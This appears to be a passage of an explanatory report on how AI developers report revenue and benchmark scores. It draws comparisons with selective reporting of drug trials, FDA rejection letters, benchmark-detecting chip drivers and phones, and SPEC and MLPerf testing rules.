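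Both figures can be right. If Anthropic earned $3.9 billion in each of May and June, it needed only about $2.1 billion a month from January to April to reach the half-year total. A company growing that fast will always have a run-rate well above its recent average.

The choice of revenue figure still greatly affects how expensive the company looks. AllMind's multiple of 20.5 for Anthropic's May valuation rises to about 30 if annualized first-half revenue replaces the run-rate (965 ÷ 32.4). The run-rate is not necessarily more misleading, because a company that keeps growing will earn more in the next year than its run-rate implies. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, who expected it to pick up again in the fourth.

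Auditors usually review half-year figures without fully auditing them, but those figures follow fixed accounting rules, and investors can sue over errors in them. The accounting rules don't define a run-rate, however, and a company can choose which month to base it on.

Official accounts also need interpretation. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to a rise in the value of its shares. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, so a higher share price increased the liability it recorded for them.

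SpaceX's prospectus gives three measures of how many people use its AI. It counts about 1.3 billion accounts that were active on Grok or the social network X in the past year, 550 million people who used either in a month, and 117 million who used Grok's AI features in a month. Only the last measures AI use, and it is less than a tenth of the first. The AI division's revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 includes X's, so it doesn't measure how much Grok earned.

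Anthropic will provide much of the future income of SpaceX's AI division. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, although either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months. That is $15 billion a year, almost five times the AI division's revenue in 2025. SpaceX warns that some of its computing customers may need outside capital to pay their bills. If investors lost interest in one AI developer, a rival that rents computers to it could lose revenue too.

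### What was false in the AI-washing cases

The best-known American cases of AI washing involved companies that claimed to have AI they didn't have, or hid the people who were doing its work:

| Company | Claim | What was false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such ability | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser and offered expert AI forecasts | The SEC found both claims false | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
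| Presto Automation | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People helped with the great majority of orders, and the first version belonged to another company | SEC order without a fine, January 2025 |
| Nate | Its shopping app used AI to complete purchases | Workers abroad completed them, and the true automation rate was close to zero | Fraud charges against the founder, April 2025 |

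None of these companies trained leading models. Delphia and Global Predictions were investment advisers, and the SEC penalised them for misleading clients rather than shareholders. Presto was a listed company that sold technology to restaurants. The SEC did not fine Presto, taking into account the company's cooperation and weak finances.

The Nate case is closest to the situation of private developers raising money. Prosecutors allege that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million while giving investors false automation rates. An automation rate is a performance score, so a false score can be the basis of a fraud case. The alleged facts were extreme, however, since the company had told investors that its app handled more than 90% of purchases automatically.

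Shareholders have sued larger companies. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks such cases, counted 15 American class actions related to AI in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023. In June 2025, Apple's shareholders accused the company of exaggerating how soon its Siri assistant would get new AI features. These lawsuits are only accusations, and lawyers often file them after a large fall in a share price.

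The SEC examiners' priorities for 2026 included the accuracy of AI claims, but they inspect investment advisers and brokers, not AI developers. Some shareholder suits may also be harder to bring against SpaceX, which listed that year, because its bylaws send certain claims to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides them instead of a court. The SEC made such clauses easier to adopt in September 2025, when it announced that they would not delay an offering. SpaceX warns that its rules could limit shareholders' ability to pursue claims.

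A company that expects fewer lawsuits has less reason to list every risk. This may partly explain why SpaceX's risk factors are shorter than Anthropic's, though two companies are too few to tell.

### Whether an inflated score could break the law

A false statement breaks securities law only if it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy. Courts don't count vague praise, which lawyers call *puffery*, as material. SpaceX's description of Grok as one of the most advanced models in the world is probably puffery, but a statement that a model answered 88% of a benchmark's questions correctly is specific enough to check.

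An invented score would be the easiest case to prove, particularly at a start-up whose main asset is its model. Researchers have found less clear-cut conduct at AI developers. Investors could call Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4 a misleading half-truth, because it belonged to a version that the public couldn't download. But they would struggle to show that one model's ranking was important to the value of Meta's shares, because the company earns nearly all its money from advertising.

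Publishing the best of many scores is even harder to challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. An omission counts only if it makes something the company said misleading. A developer that tests 27 variants and truthfully reports the score of the one it releases has probably stayed within the law, unless it also implied that it had tested only one.

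Shareholders suing over a launch post would have to prove that the company knew about contamination or recklessly ignored it. This is difficult because retesting rarely reveals what a developer knew.

Shareholders must also connect the false statement to a loss, and their experts often use event studies to do so. The lack of evidence that scores alone move share prices would therefore help a developer in court. The Llama 4 episode would be especially difficult to study because new American tariffs were causing large swings in the stock market in April 2025, when it happened.

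Courts have let investors sue over statements about how well a model works. Upstart, a lending company, told investors that its AI judged borrowers better than traditional credit scores did, and its shares fell sharply in 2022 when its results disappointed. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio dismissed some of the shareholders' claims because the statements at issue were puffery, but let others proceed, including claims over the model's advantage over credit scores. Upstart's statement compared a model with a rival method, much as a benchmark result does, but its whole business depended on the comparison.

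Consumer protection law has come closer to punishing an inflated test score. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when it scored 53% in independent tests on general text. The model's developer had trained it mostly on academic writing. The test score of a contaminated or narrowly tuned language model can mislead buyers in the same way. The commission acted for customers, so it didn't have to show that the claim affected anyone's investment.

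A developer with a weak claim can reduce its legal risk by putting the exact score in a launch post for customers and keeping the prospectus vague. SpaceX's statement about GPQA Diamond would be hard to challenge in court because it contains no number that could be wrong.

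## Reporting distortions in biotechnology

Biotechnology companies and AI developers sell shares under the same securities laws, but researchers can check the biotechnology companies' claims much more thoroughly. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its phase II and III trials, including the failures. Researchers can then compare those files with what the company told the public. No regulator holds such a complete record of an AI developer's tests.

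Small biotechnology companies also depend heavily on investors. Many spend years without a product to sell, so they have fewer people besides investors to impress. A single trial can decide what a company is worth. Suppose a company's only drug would be worth $2 billion if it worked, and investors think it has a 40% chance. The company is worth about $800 million the day before the trial results, and either $2 billion or almost nothing the day after. Alphabet, by comparison, lost less than 8% of its market value after the Bard error. If investor pressure distorts what companies report, the distortion should be easier to find in biotechnology than in AI.

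Phase II trials test a drug on a small group of patients, and Phase III trials test it on a larger group. The FDA relies mainly on Phase III results when deciding whether to approve a drug. Within 60 days of receiving an application, the FDA checks whether it is complete enough to review, and if not, sends a *refuse-to-file letter*. If the FDA rejects the application after review, it sends a *complete response letter* with its reasons. Until 2025 the FDA generally kept both kinds of letter confidential while a drug was unapproved, so companies could choose how to describe them.

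### How companies describe rejections

In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 complete response letters, which the agency sends when it declines to approve a drug, with the companies' press releases about them. The letters, sent between 2008 and 2013, gave 687 reasons, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them (14%). Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and another 13 press releases mentioned none of the reasons in the letter. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

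Karst and Torrente (2015) object in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* that these figures don't show how many of the reasons were important to investors, or how many of the companies had to report to the SEC. They also point out that the FDA had wanted to publish the letters for years, so its staff were not neutral. The first objection weakens the 14% figure, since a letter may list minor problems alongside a fatal one. But in 32 of the letters the FDA called for a new clinical trial, and press releases mentioned this in only 19 cases. Almost any investor would want to know about a new trial, since it can delay a drug for years.

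Companies are much more willing to announce good news. CSPI's *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA* reports that they usually announced their applications within a week. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that they rarely disclosed a refusal to review one:

| News | Cases the company made public | Reasons it disclosed |
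|---|---|---|
| Company applied for approval, 2010–2016 | 222 of 249 (89%) | Not applicable |
| FDA rejected the drug, 2008–2013 | 50 of 61 (82%) | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| FDA refused to review the application, 2008–2017 | 16 of 103 (16%) | 35 of 644 (5%) |

The three samples cover different drugs, so the comparison is rough. Companies may disclose rejections more often than refusals because investors know roughly when to expect the FDA's final decision. Disclosure theory predicts that companies find it harder to stay silent when outsiders know they have news.

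Chahal and colleagues also found that companies listed in the United States disclosed only a third of their refuse-to-file letters (14 of 42), but private companies disclosed just one of 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to list. This is the opposite of what we would expect if stock market investors only discouraged companies from disclosing bad news. Securities law probably explains much of the difference, since it can require listed companies to disclose important news. Private companies may also have told their investors about the letters in confidence.

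Of these studies, Lurie's comes closest to isolating the influence of investors, because they are a main audience for press releases about unapproved drugs. But patients, business partners and competitors also read these releases, and Lurie and colleagues didn't compare companies that urgently needed money with companies that didn't.

### Antidepressant trials missing from the journals

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA files with journal articles on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and companies had published all but one of these. Of the other 36, 22 were missing from the journals, 11 appeared in articles that made the results look positive, and only three appeared as the FDA had judged them. Overall, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the FDA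 had judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

The missing trials also made the drugs look more effective. The benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations of patients' scores in the journals but 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published benefit was about a third too large.

A company can also hide a failed trial by combining it with others. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that 32 of the 74 trials were not published individually, although 23 of those appeared in articles that pooled several trials. Only 12% of the pooled articles examined the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine contributed to 44 articles.

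*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes a more recent example. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine had each failed, and the only article about them combined their results. The article also used a method other than the main one to account for patients who had dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues combined the results that the FDA had used, the p-value was 0.27, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

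This is strong evidence of selective reporting, but only weak evidence that pressure from investors caused it. The companies included Pfizer, Eli Lilly and GlaxoSmithKline, which had plenty of income from other drugs. Their articles reached the doctors who decide what to prescribe, so sales are a more obvious motive than the share price. Journal editors may also have been less interested in failed trials.

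### Trial results from large and small companies

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, compared companies of different sizes. They collected 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website where companies and universities register trials and report results. They converted each p-value to a *z-score*, which is higher when chance is a less likely explanation for the result. A z-score above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, which normally counts as significant.

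Adda and colleagues found no cluster of results just above a z-score of 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance, as there would be if researchers often adjusted their analyses to turn near misses into successes. But in phase III trials by smaller companies, the number of results jumped at the threshold and remained high beyond it, which suggests that some of these companies had left out results that fell short.

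Companies' results were also significant more often in phase III (70.6%) than in phase II (45.7%). For universities and government bodies, the figure was about 35% in both phases. Companies may have dropped their weaker drugs after phase II, which saves money and spares patients pointless trials. To measure this, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how likely a company was to continue after each phase II result, then calculated how many significant phase III results this selection should produce.

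| Percentage points | Ten largest companies | All other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Explained by dropping weaker drugs | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Unexplained | 3.4 | 18.4 |

The unexplained part for the largest companies is small enough to be due to chance. Smaller companies continued to phase III more often after weak results, yet their phase III trials succeeded more often than expected. Adda and colleagues tried 56 definitions of a large company and found a similar pattern.

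One weakness of the analysis by Adda and colleagues is its assumption that a phase III trial should produce about the same z-score as a similar phase II trial. When a drug works, the expected z-score rises with the size of the trial, doubling with four times as many patients. Adda and colleagues took the size of the phase II trial into account, but if smaller companies expanded their trials more than larger companies did between phases, some of the unexplained successes could be genuine.

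The size comparison doesn't isolate the effect of investors either. Smaller companies depend more on investors, but they also have less reputation to lose, which is the explanation Adda and colleagues suggest. The "other" companies include every drug company outside the top ten, and some of those earn large profits.

The phase II results count somewhat against the investor explanation. A small company often has to raise money after phase II to pay for phase III, so if it distorted results to impress investors, phase II should also show a jump at the threshold. Adda and colleagues found none. The jump appears in phase III, which matters most for FDA approval, and approval brings both sales and investment. A better test would compare companies by how many months of cash they had left when they reported their results.

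### Research that takes too long to pay off

Investors could also influence which drugs companies develop. Budish, Roin and Williams studied cancer research in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015). Patients with advanced cancer usually die sooner, so researchers can quickly see whether a drug extends their lives. Trials of prevention and of treatments for early cancer take much longer.

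Budish and colleagues found that private companies invested less in research that required long trials. They estimated that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life as a result. If the estimate is roughly right, favoring drugs with shorter trials can do a great deal of harm even when companies report every result honestly.

Impatient investors or managers are one possible cause, and the patent system is another. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application date, and companies usually apply before trials begin. A drug that needs three years of trials therefore has up to 17 years of protected sales, while one that needs 12 has up to eight. Even a company with perfectly patient shareholders would prefer the first. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* adds that drugs for late-stage cancer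 cost less to develop.

Budish and colleagues examined a policy of letting companies use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that stands in for survival, such as whether a tumour shrinks. This shortens trials but helps patients only if the measurement predicts survival. AI benchmarks have a similar weakness.

### What Theranos's investors failed to check

Private investors don't always check a company's claims, even when they have a lot of money at stake. Theranos, a blood-testing company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, raised more than $700 million and reached a valuation of about $9 billion. It said its own machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, but it ran most of them on ordinary commercial machines. Holmes also gave investors a report with the drug company Pfizer's logo on it, and they could have learned by calling Pfizer that it had not endorsed the report.

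Theranos mostly avoided FDA review because it ran its tests in its own laboratories, and the FDA rarely required approval for such tests. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the problems in 2015, and a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022. The case shows that a high valuation is poor evidence that anyone has tested the technology, though we can't tell from one fraud how often investors are careless.

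### Registering trials and fixing outcomes in advance

Registration makes it harder to hide a failed trial, because the public can see that the trial exists before anyone knows the result. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. The next year, according to Turner and colleagues, registrations rose 73% in five months. A 2007 law required companies to register many trials and report their results.

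Turner and colleagues repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Companies had accurately published seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. The published benefit was 0.05 standard deviations too large, half the error for the older drugs. The error almost disappeared with a narrower choice of doses.

The 2022 study's list of trials also suggests that registration helped. It includes no registry number for any of the six unpublished trials. All eight negative trials with a registry number were published in journals, although two appeared only in the combined desvenlafaxine article. Unregistered trials were probably older on average, so some of the difference may reflect changing reporting habits. Turner and colleagues also think that lawsuits and public attention could have improved reporting without the new rules.

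Researchers who register a trial also have to state its *primary outcome*, the main result they will judge the treatment by. This stops them from measuring ten things and presenting the best one as the goal. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their outcomes, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, only two of 25 did. Better standard treatments may have made it harder for new ones to show a benefit, but the drop is large. These trials were publicly funded, so researchers can be tempted to choose flattering outcomes even without pressure from shareholders.

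Many trial sponsors ignore the reporting law. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. In a 2020 paper, they found that 41% had met the one-year deadline and 64% had reported results at all. According to Turner and colleagues, the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines by 2022 but had not done so. Companies complied more often than universities, and larger sponsors more often than smaller ones.

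### Publishing the rejection letters

The FDA has also tried to reduce companies' control over bad news. It published a first batch of complete response letters on July 10, 2025. That September it posted 89 more and said it would release new letters as it sent them, according to the consumer newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Informatics News, 2015) explains that the European Medicines Agency already had to publish its reasons for rejecting drugs.

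Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that the FDA paused publication of the letters in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company, confirmed the pause in July, and resumed publication days later. Industry lawyers say the letters contain trade secrets, and one argued in June that publishing them breaks the FDA's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert*. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, said he had decided against publishing them because removing confidential details would take too many staff.

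*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported another apparent pause on November 12. However, *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) analyzes letters that Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics received later that month, so it is unclear how much the pause has changed.

Publication of the FDA's rejection letters may already be affecting what companies tell investors. Citeline's *Complete Response Letters* cites the rejection of a Biohaven drug as an example of changing communication strategies. One case can't establish a trend, but researchers could repeat Lurie's comparison using letters from after 2025. If press releases now mention many more of the FDA's reasons, the threat of publication is probably leading companies to disclose more.

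### Which lessons apply to AI

Drug trials are easier to police than AI benchmarks because each trial has a fixed primary outcome, whereas an AI developer can choose among dozens of scores. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which one leads on each of 20 unrelated benchmarks. Each model has a 99% chance of leading on at least five. Either developer could then publish a chart of five wins, but the chart would be little evidence that its model was better unless the developer had chosen those benchmarks in advance.

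AI developers could register their tests too. Before testing a model for release, a developer could give an outside body a list of the benchmarks, the settings, and the number of versions and attempts. Readers would then know whether a published score was the best of 27. Developers test models constantly during training and couldn't register every experiment, so a registry would work best for final tests. They would also need to register new tests after major updates, since an AI model can change after release in ways an approved drug does not.

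The FDA can demand complete results because it can refuse to approve a drug. AI developers need no such approval in most places, and disclosure laws cover only some of their tests. Medical journals had no legal power over drug companies, yet registrations rose sharply when the journals refused to publish unregistered trials. Leaderboard operators and large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers by ignoring scores from unregistered tests. Low compliance with the 2007 law suggests that someone would also have to check the registry and penalise missing results.

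Repeating a drug trial takes years and many patients, but outsiders can rerun a public AI benchmark within days of a model's release. They can't rerun dangerous-capability tests on unreleased models, so registering tests in advance would be most valuable there. An outside body would then know that a developer had planned a test, even if the developer never published the result.

The refuse-to-file letters suggest that AI developers may disclose more bad news after going public, because securities law gives them more reason to. But the law generally requires disclosure only of news that matters to the company as a whole. In the study by Chahal and colleagues, companies with more than 1,250 employees disclosed two of the FDA's 235 reasons for refusing their applications, while smaller companies disclosed 33 of 408. A poor safety result could matter even less to the finances of an AI developer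 worth more than $1 trillion.

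## Benchmark manipulation in the semiconductor industry

Chip benchmarks resemble AI benchmarks more closely than drug trials do. Buyers, reviewers and financial analysts compare chips by standard test scores, outsiders can rerun most tests within hours, and a chipmaker can raise a score through software, without changing the chip. A *driver* passes a program's instructions to a graphics chip, and a *compiler* translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. Chipmakers write their own drivers and often their own compilers, and can tune either to a popular test, much as an AI developer can fine-tune a finished model for a leaderboard.

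Tuning isn't always dishonest. If a new driver draws the same picture with less work in every game, players benefit. The score becomes misleading when the software detects a test and does something it wouldn't do for other programs.

### Graphics drivers that recognised a test

In 2001 many reviewers judged graphics cards by their frame rate in the game Quake III Arena. The website HardOCP suspected that the Canadian chipmaker ATI had written its driver to look for the game by name, so the site changed every "Quake" in the program file to "Quack" and ran the game again on the same computer. According to Slashdot's *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?*, the renamed game ran about 15% slower, so the name alone had been raising the frame rate.

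Tom's Hardware's *RADEON 8500* explains that the driver changed how the card used *MIP maps*, the smaller copies of an image that a game applies to distant surfaces. This reduced the card's work but made the picture visibly worse.

The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI, arguing that players shouldn't treat one game as the ultimate benchmark and that the driver affected every owner equally. The article would have objected if ATI had sent reviewers a better driver than customers got. By that standard, ATI behaved better than Meta did with Llama 4.

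ATI had a new driver ready by mid-November. AnandTech found that the images it produced now matched those from Nvidia's competing card, and that ATI's card was less than 4% slower in Quake III. ATI also said its other Quake III optimisations now worked in every game built on the same software. Being caught seems to have pushed ATI towards improvements that customers could use.

Nvidia's case in 2003 involved 3DMark03, a program made only to test graphics cards. The *Audit Report* (2003) from Futuremark, the test's maker, describes eight ways Nvidia's drivers detected it. In one scene the camera always follows the same path, so the driver cut off the sky just outside the camera's view. In another case the driver replaced the test's instructions for drawing water with easier ones that gave a similar picture.

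Paying members of Futuremark's testing programme had a version of the test with a movable camera, and when they turned it they could see where the sky ended. Futuremark then made trivial changes to the test's code, such as swapping two of the slots that hold data, while keeping the amount of work the same. The score of one Nvidia card fell from 5,806 to 4,679, so the driver's detection of the test had inflated it by 24%. The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03* reports that an ATI card's score fell by 1.9%, and that ATI admitted tuning its drivers for the test and promised to stop. Researchers now test AI models the same way, by slightly altering a programming task and checking whether the score falls.

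Futuremark released the altered test to the public, but eleven days after the audit it withdrew its accusation of cheating in a joint statement with Nvidia (The Register, 2003). Chipmakers helped pay for 3DMark through membership fees, and Nvidia had recently left the programme, so Futuremark had a financial reason to settle the dispute. Arena and Epoch AI have a similar conflict of interest when they depend on the developers they test.

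Tom's Hardware later found that a newer Nvidia driver had reactivated the optimisations for the altered test. One model of card scored 21% higher with the newer driver, while an older Nvidia card gained only 2%.

### Phones that ran faster during benchmarks

A phone normally limits its processor's speed to save power and avoid overheating. Its maker can lift those limits whenever a benchmark app opens.

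In *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, Klug and Shimpi (2013) investigated a forum user's claim that Samsung ran the phone's graphics chip faster in benchmarks than in other apps. In one version of the phone, the chip ran at 532 MHz in certain benchmarks but at 480 MHz in even the most demanding games. The higher speed raised the result of one test by 13.9%. The phone's software also contained a list of benchmark apps and the label "BenchmarkBooster".

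*Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4* (Shimpi and Klug, 2013) quotes Samsung's reply that the phone lowered its top speed only for certain games that might overload it. This reply doesn't explain why the software listed benchmarks by name. Buyers in California sued, and in 2019 Samsung agreed to a $2.8 million settlement that offered them up to $10 each, according to Honaker (2019). Samsung also promised not to manipulate benchmarks for three years, Android Police (2019) reported.

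Other makers were doing much the same. Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, found that eight of 13 devices, made by Samsung, HTC, LG and ASUS, detected at least one benchmark and immediately ran their processors at full speed. The gains were mostly below 10%, but many of these phones used the same chips, so marketing departments could promote even a lead of a few percent.

Huawei's gains in 2018 were far larger. In *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour*, Frumusanu and Cutress (2018) tested a phone from its Honor brand with a special version of a graphics benchmark that let them switch the phone's benchmark detection on and off. The phone drew 67 frames per second with detection off and 127 with it on, using nearly twice as much power. UL (2018), which had taken over Futuremark, compared its public 3DMark app with an identical private one. Scores on the public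 app were up to 47% higher, and UL removed four Huawei and Honor models from its rankings. According to Android Authority (2018), Huawei promised to let users choose the faster mode, and UL agreed to restore the scores once they could.

The phone cases suggest that pressure to manipulate benchmarks came from rivals and customers rather than shareholders. An executive at Huawei, which is not listed on any stock exchange, told Frumusanu and Cutress that "others do the same testing, get high scores, and Huawei cannot stay silent". Apple, one of the most valuable listed companies in the world, was one of only two phone makers that Shimpi and Klug cleared of benchmark manipulation in 2013.

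Phone makers still manipulate benchmarks. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) reports scores up to 24% higher on the public app than on a non-public version, and phone surfaces hotter than 50°C. The manufacturer, Nubia, responded that benchmarks indicate a phone's potential under "controlled, high-load conditions", according to Android Authority's *These gaming phones got busted for cheating* (2026). The delisting may not have deterred Nubia. In *Viel Leistung mit fragwürdigen Methoden*, Schmidt marked down the next model, the RedMagic 12 Pro, because its scores on the public and press versions of 3DMark also differed suspiciously.

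### Intel's compiler and 2,600 SPEC results

Companies that buy servers often compare them by scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit whose members include chipmakers and computer makers. SPEC's CPU 2017 benchmark runs real programs, including xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another.

In early 2024 SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had been using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up the xalancbmk benchmark, according to a note reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*. The optimization had "narrow applicability", so customers couldn't expect the same gain in their own work. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit.

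The effect on overall scores was limited. SPEC combines the ten programs in this part of the benchmark by multiplying their results and taking the tenth root. Even if the compiler had doubled the speed of xalancbmk, the overall score would have risen by only about 7% (2^(1/10) ≈ 1.07), though a few percent can still change which server looks best.

SPEC added its note to more than 2,600 results and stopped publishing new ones from that version of the compiler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. Most of the marked results were for a family of server chips that Intel had launched in January 2023, so some had been public for about a year. Some were for servers from Dell, which had used Intel's compiler but hadn't written it.

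A similar dispute arose in March 2026 over an Intel tool that rewrites parts of finished programs to make them faster. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026) reports that the tool raised some scores on the Geekbench benchmark by up to 40% and the overall score by up to 8%. The tool worked with only a short list of programs, including Geekbench. Club386's *Geekbench is unhappy about Intel’s Binary Optimisation due to potentially inflated scores* reports that the gain disappeared on a new version of the benchmark, so the tool seems to have targeted particular program files.

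Intel was more open than the phone makers. It left its optimization tool off by default and told reviewers about it, as HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* acknowledges. The scores still weren't comparable with those of other chips. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6.7* (2026) announced a version that detects the tool and marks results obtained with it as invalid.

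### Rules for testing and publishing

Computer makers founded SPEC in 1988 to replace speed claims that nobody could compare. Its first benchmark included a program that spent nearly all its time on one line of code. Compilers that reorganised that line's work raised the program's score several times, and SPEC dropped the program in 1992. SPEC has since built up detailed *run rules*, which govern how companies test their machines and what they must publish.

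For a *base* score, a company must use the same compiler settings for every program written in the same language. It can tune the settings for each program separately but must report that result as a *peak* score. The hardware and software must also be on sale within about three months of publication. Rule 1.4 favours optimisations that help a wide range of programs. The note about Intel's compiler cites this rule, according to Neowin's *Intel again accused of faking true CPU performance*.

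SPEC publishes a full record with each result. In December 2025, for example, it published results for a server from xFusion, listing the tester and sponsor, the dates when the hardware and software became available, and how long each run took (SPEC, 2025). The first program took 324, 326 and 323 seconds in its three runs. SPEC counted the middle time, so xFusion couldn't report only its fastest run.

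Before SPEC publishes a company's result, a committee that includes the company's competitors reviews it. This review didn't stop Intel's optimisation, probably because reviewers could see which compiler and settings a company had used but not everything the compiler did. SPEC therefore needed the power to withdraw results after publishing them.

MLPerf, an AI industry benchmark that began in 2018, has similar rules, but it tests hardware, measuring how quickly computer systems train and run AI models. In its *closed division*, everyone uses the same models and, in the training tests, must train them to a set level of accuracy. Companies submit their code and examine each other's entries before publication. The rules forbid software that detects the benchmark. For training, MLPerf requires several runs, discards the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest. Some tests of trained models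 repeat the same question to check whether the system is saving time by reusing stored answers.

AI leaderboards have adopted parts of this system:

| Rule | SPEC and MLPerf | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings for everyone | Required for base scores and the closed division | Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do this in their own tests; developers' charts often don't |
| Product available to buyers | Required, or marked as not yet available | Arena promised stricter policies after Llama 4, but still tests unreleased models privately |
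| Several runs, with a fixed way to combine them | Required | Some testers do this; developers can usually choose |
| Review by competitors before publication | Required | Almost never |
| Power to flag or withdraw results | Yes | Arena can mark scores as provisional; nobody can withdraw a score from a developer's launch post |

Google must follow strict rules when it enters its AI chips in MLPerf, but can choose its own tests and settings when it announces a new Gemini model.

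Some of these rules would be hard to transfer to AI. Someone who buys a chip can retest it years later, while a developer can change a model on its own servers without telling users. Competitors could check each other's test settings, but AI developers would be reluctant to show rivals their training data. SPEC can define correct output precisely and measure only the time taken. Many AI benchmarks measure the quality of an answer, which makes it harder to agree on whether extra training has improved the model in general or only its performance on the test.

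### Figures that matter more to investors

The driver, phone and compiler cases show that companies game scores when sales depend on them. The South China Morning Post notes that phone makers often use benchmark results in advertisements, and Futuremark said that enthusiasts, reviewers and computer makers relied on 3DMark. There is no evidence that ATI, Nvidia and Intel tuned their software to raise their share prices, though higher sales could have raised them.

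Chipmakers name their manufacturing generations partly with investors in mind. They call each generation a *node* and name it in nanometres. Until about the mid-1990s, the number roughly matched the size of a feature on the chip, such as part of a transistor, but it no longer does. A 2021 industry roadmap projected that "3-nanometre" chips would have transistor gates spaced 48 nanometres apart and their closest wires 24 nanometres apart. When the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC moved from its 20-nanometre generation to its 16-nanometre one, it kept the same wiring dimensions.

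In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7", and its planned 7-nanometre process "Intel 4". This arguably made comparisons fairer, because Intel's 10-nanometre chips had about as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's 7-nanometre chips. The names are unlikely to mislead companies that design chips for these factories, because they receive the actual dimensions. They could more easily mislead investors and journalists, who have less information. Still, the renaming is only weak evidence of investor pressure. Intel's shares fell by about 16% in a day in July 2020 after it announced a delay to its 7-nanometre process, but investors were reacting to a real delay, and Intel also uses process names to sell laptops to the public.

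In May 2022, Nvidia settled with the SEC over what it had told investors about its gaming revenue. In 2017 many people bought Nvidia's gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia reported that gaming revenue had grown by 52% in one quarter and 25% in the next, compared with a year earlier, but its quarterly reports didn't disclose that mining was an important cause. The SEC found this misleading, particularly because Nvidia had mentioned cryptocurrency demand when discussing another part of its business. Analysts had repeatedly asked how much of the gaming revenue came from miners, whose demand depended on volatile cryptocurrency prices.

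Nvidia paid $5.5 million, about eight hours of gaming revenue in the second of those quarters, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC didn't accuse it of intentional fraud, so the settlement doesn't show that Nvidia hid the information to support its share price. The case still shows that a company can mislead investors with accurate revenue figures if it leaves out why revenue is growing. An AI developer could do this by not disclosing that much of its growth came from start-ups that would stop paying once their funding ran out. Anthropic must now explain important changes in its revenue in public quarterly reports, but OpenAI won't have to until it lists its shares.
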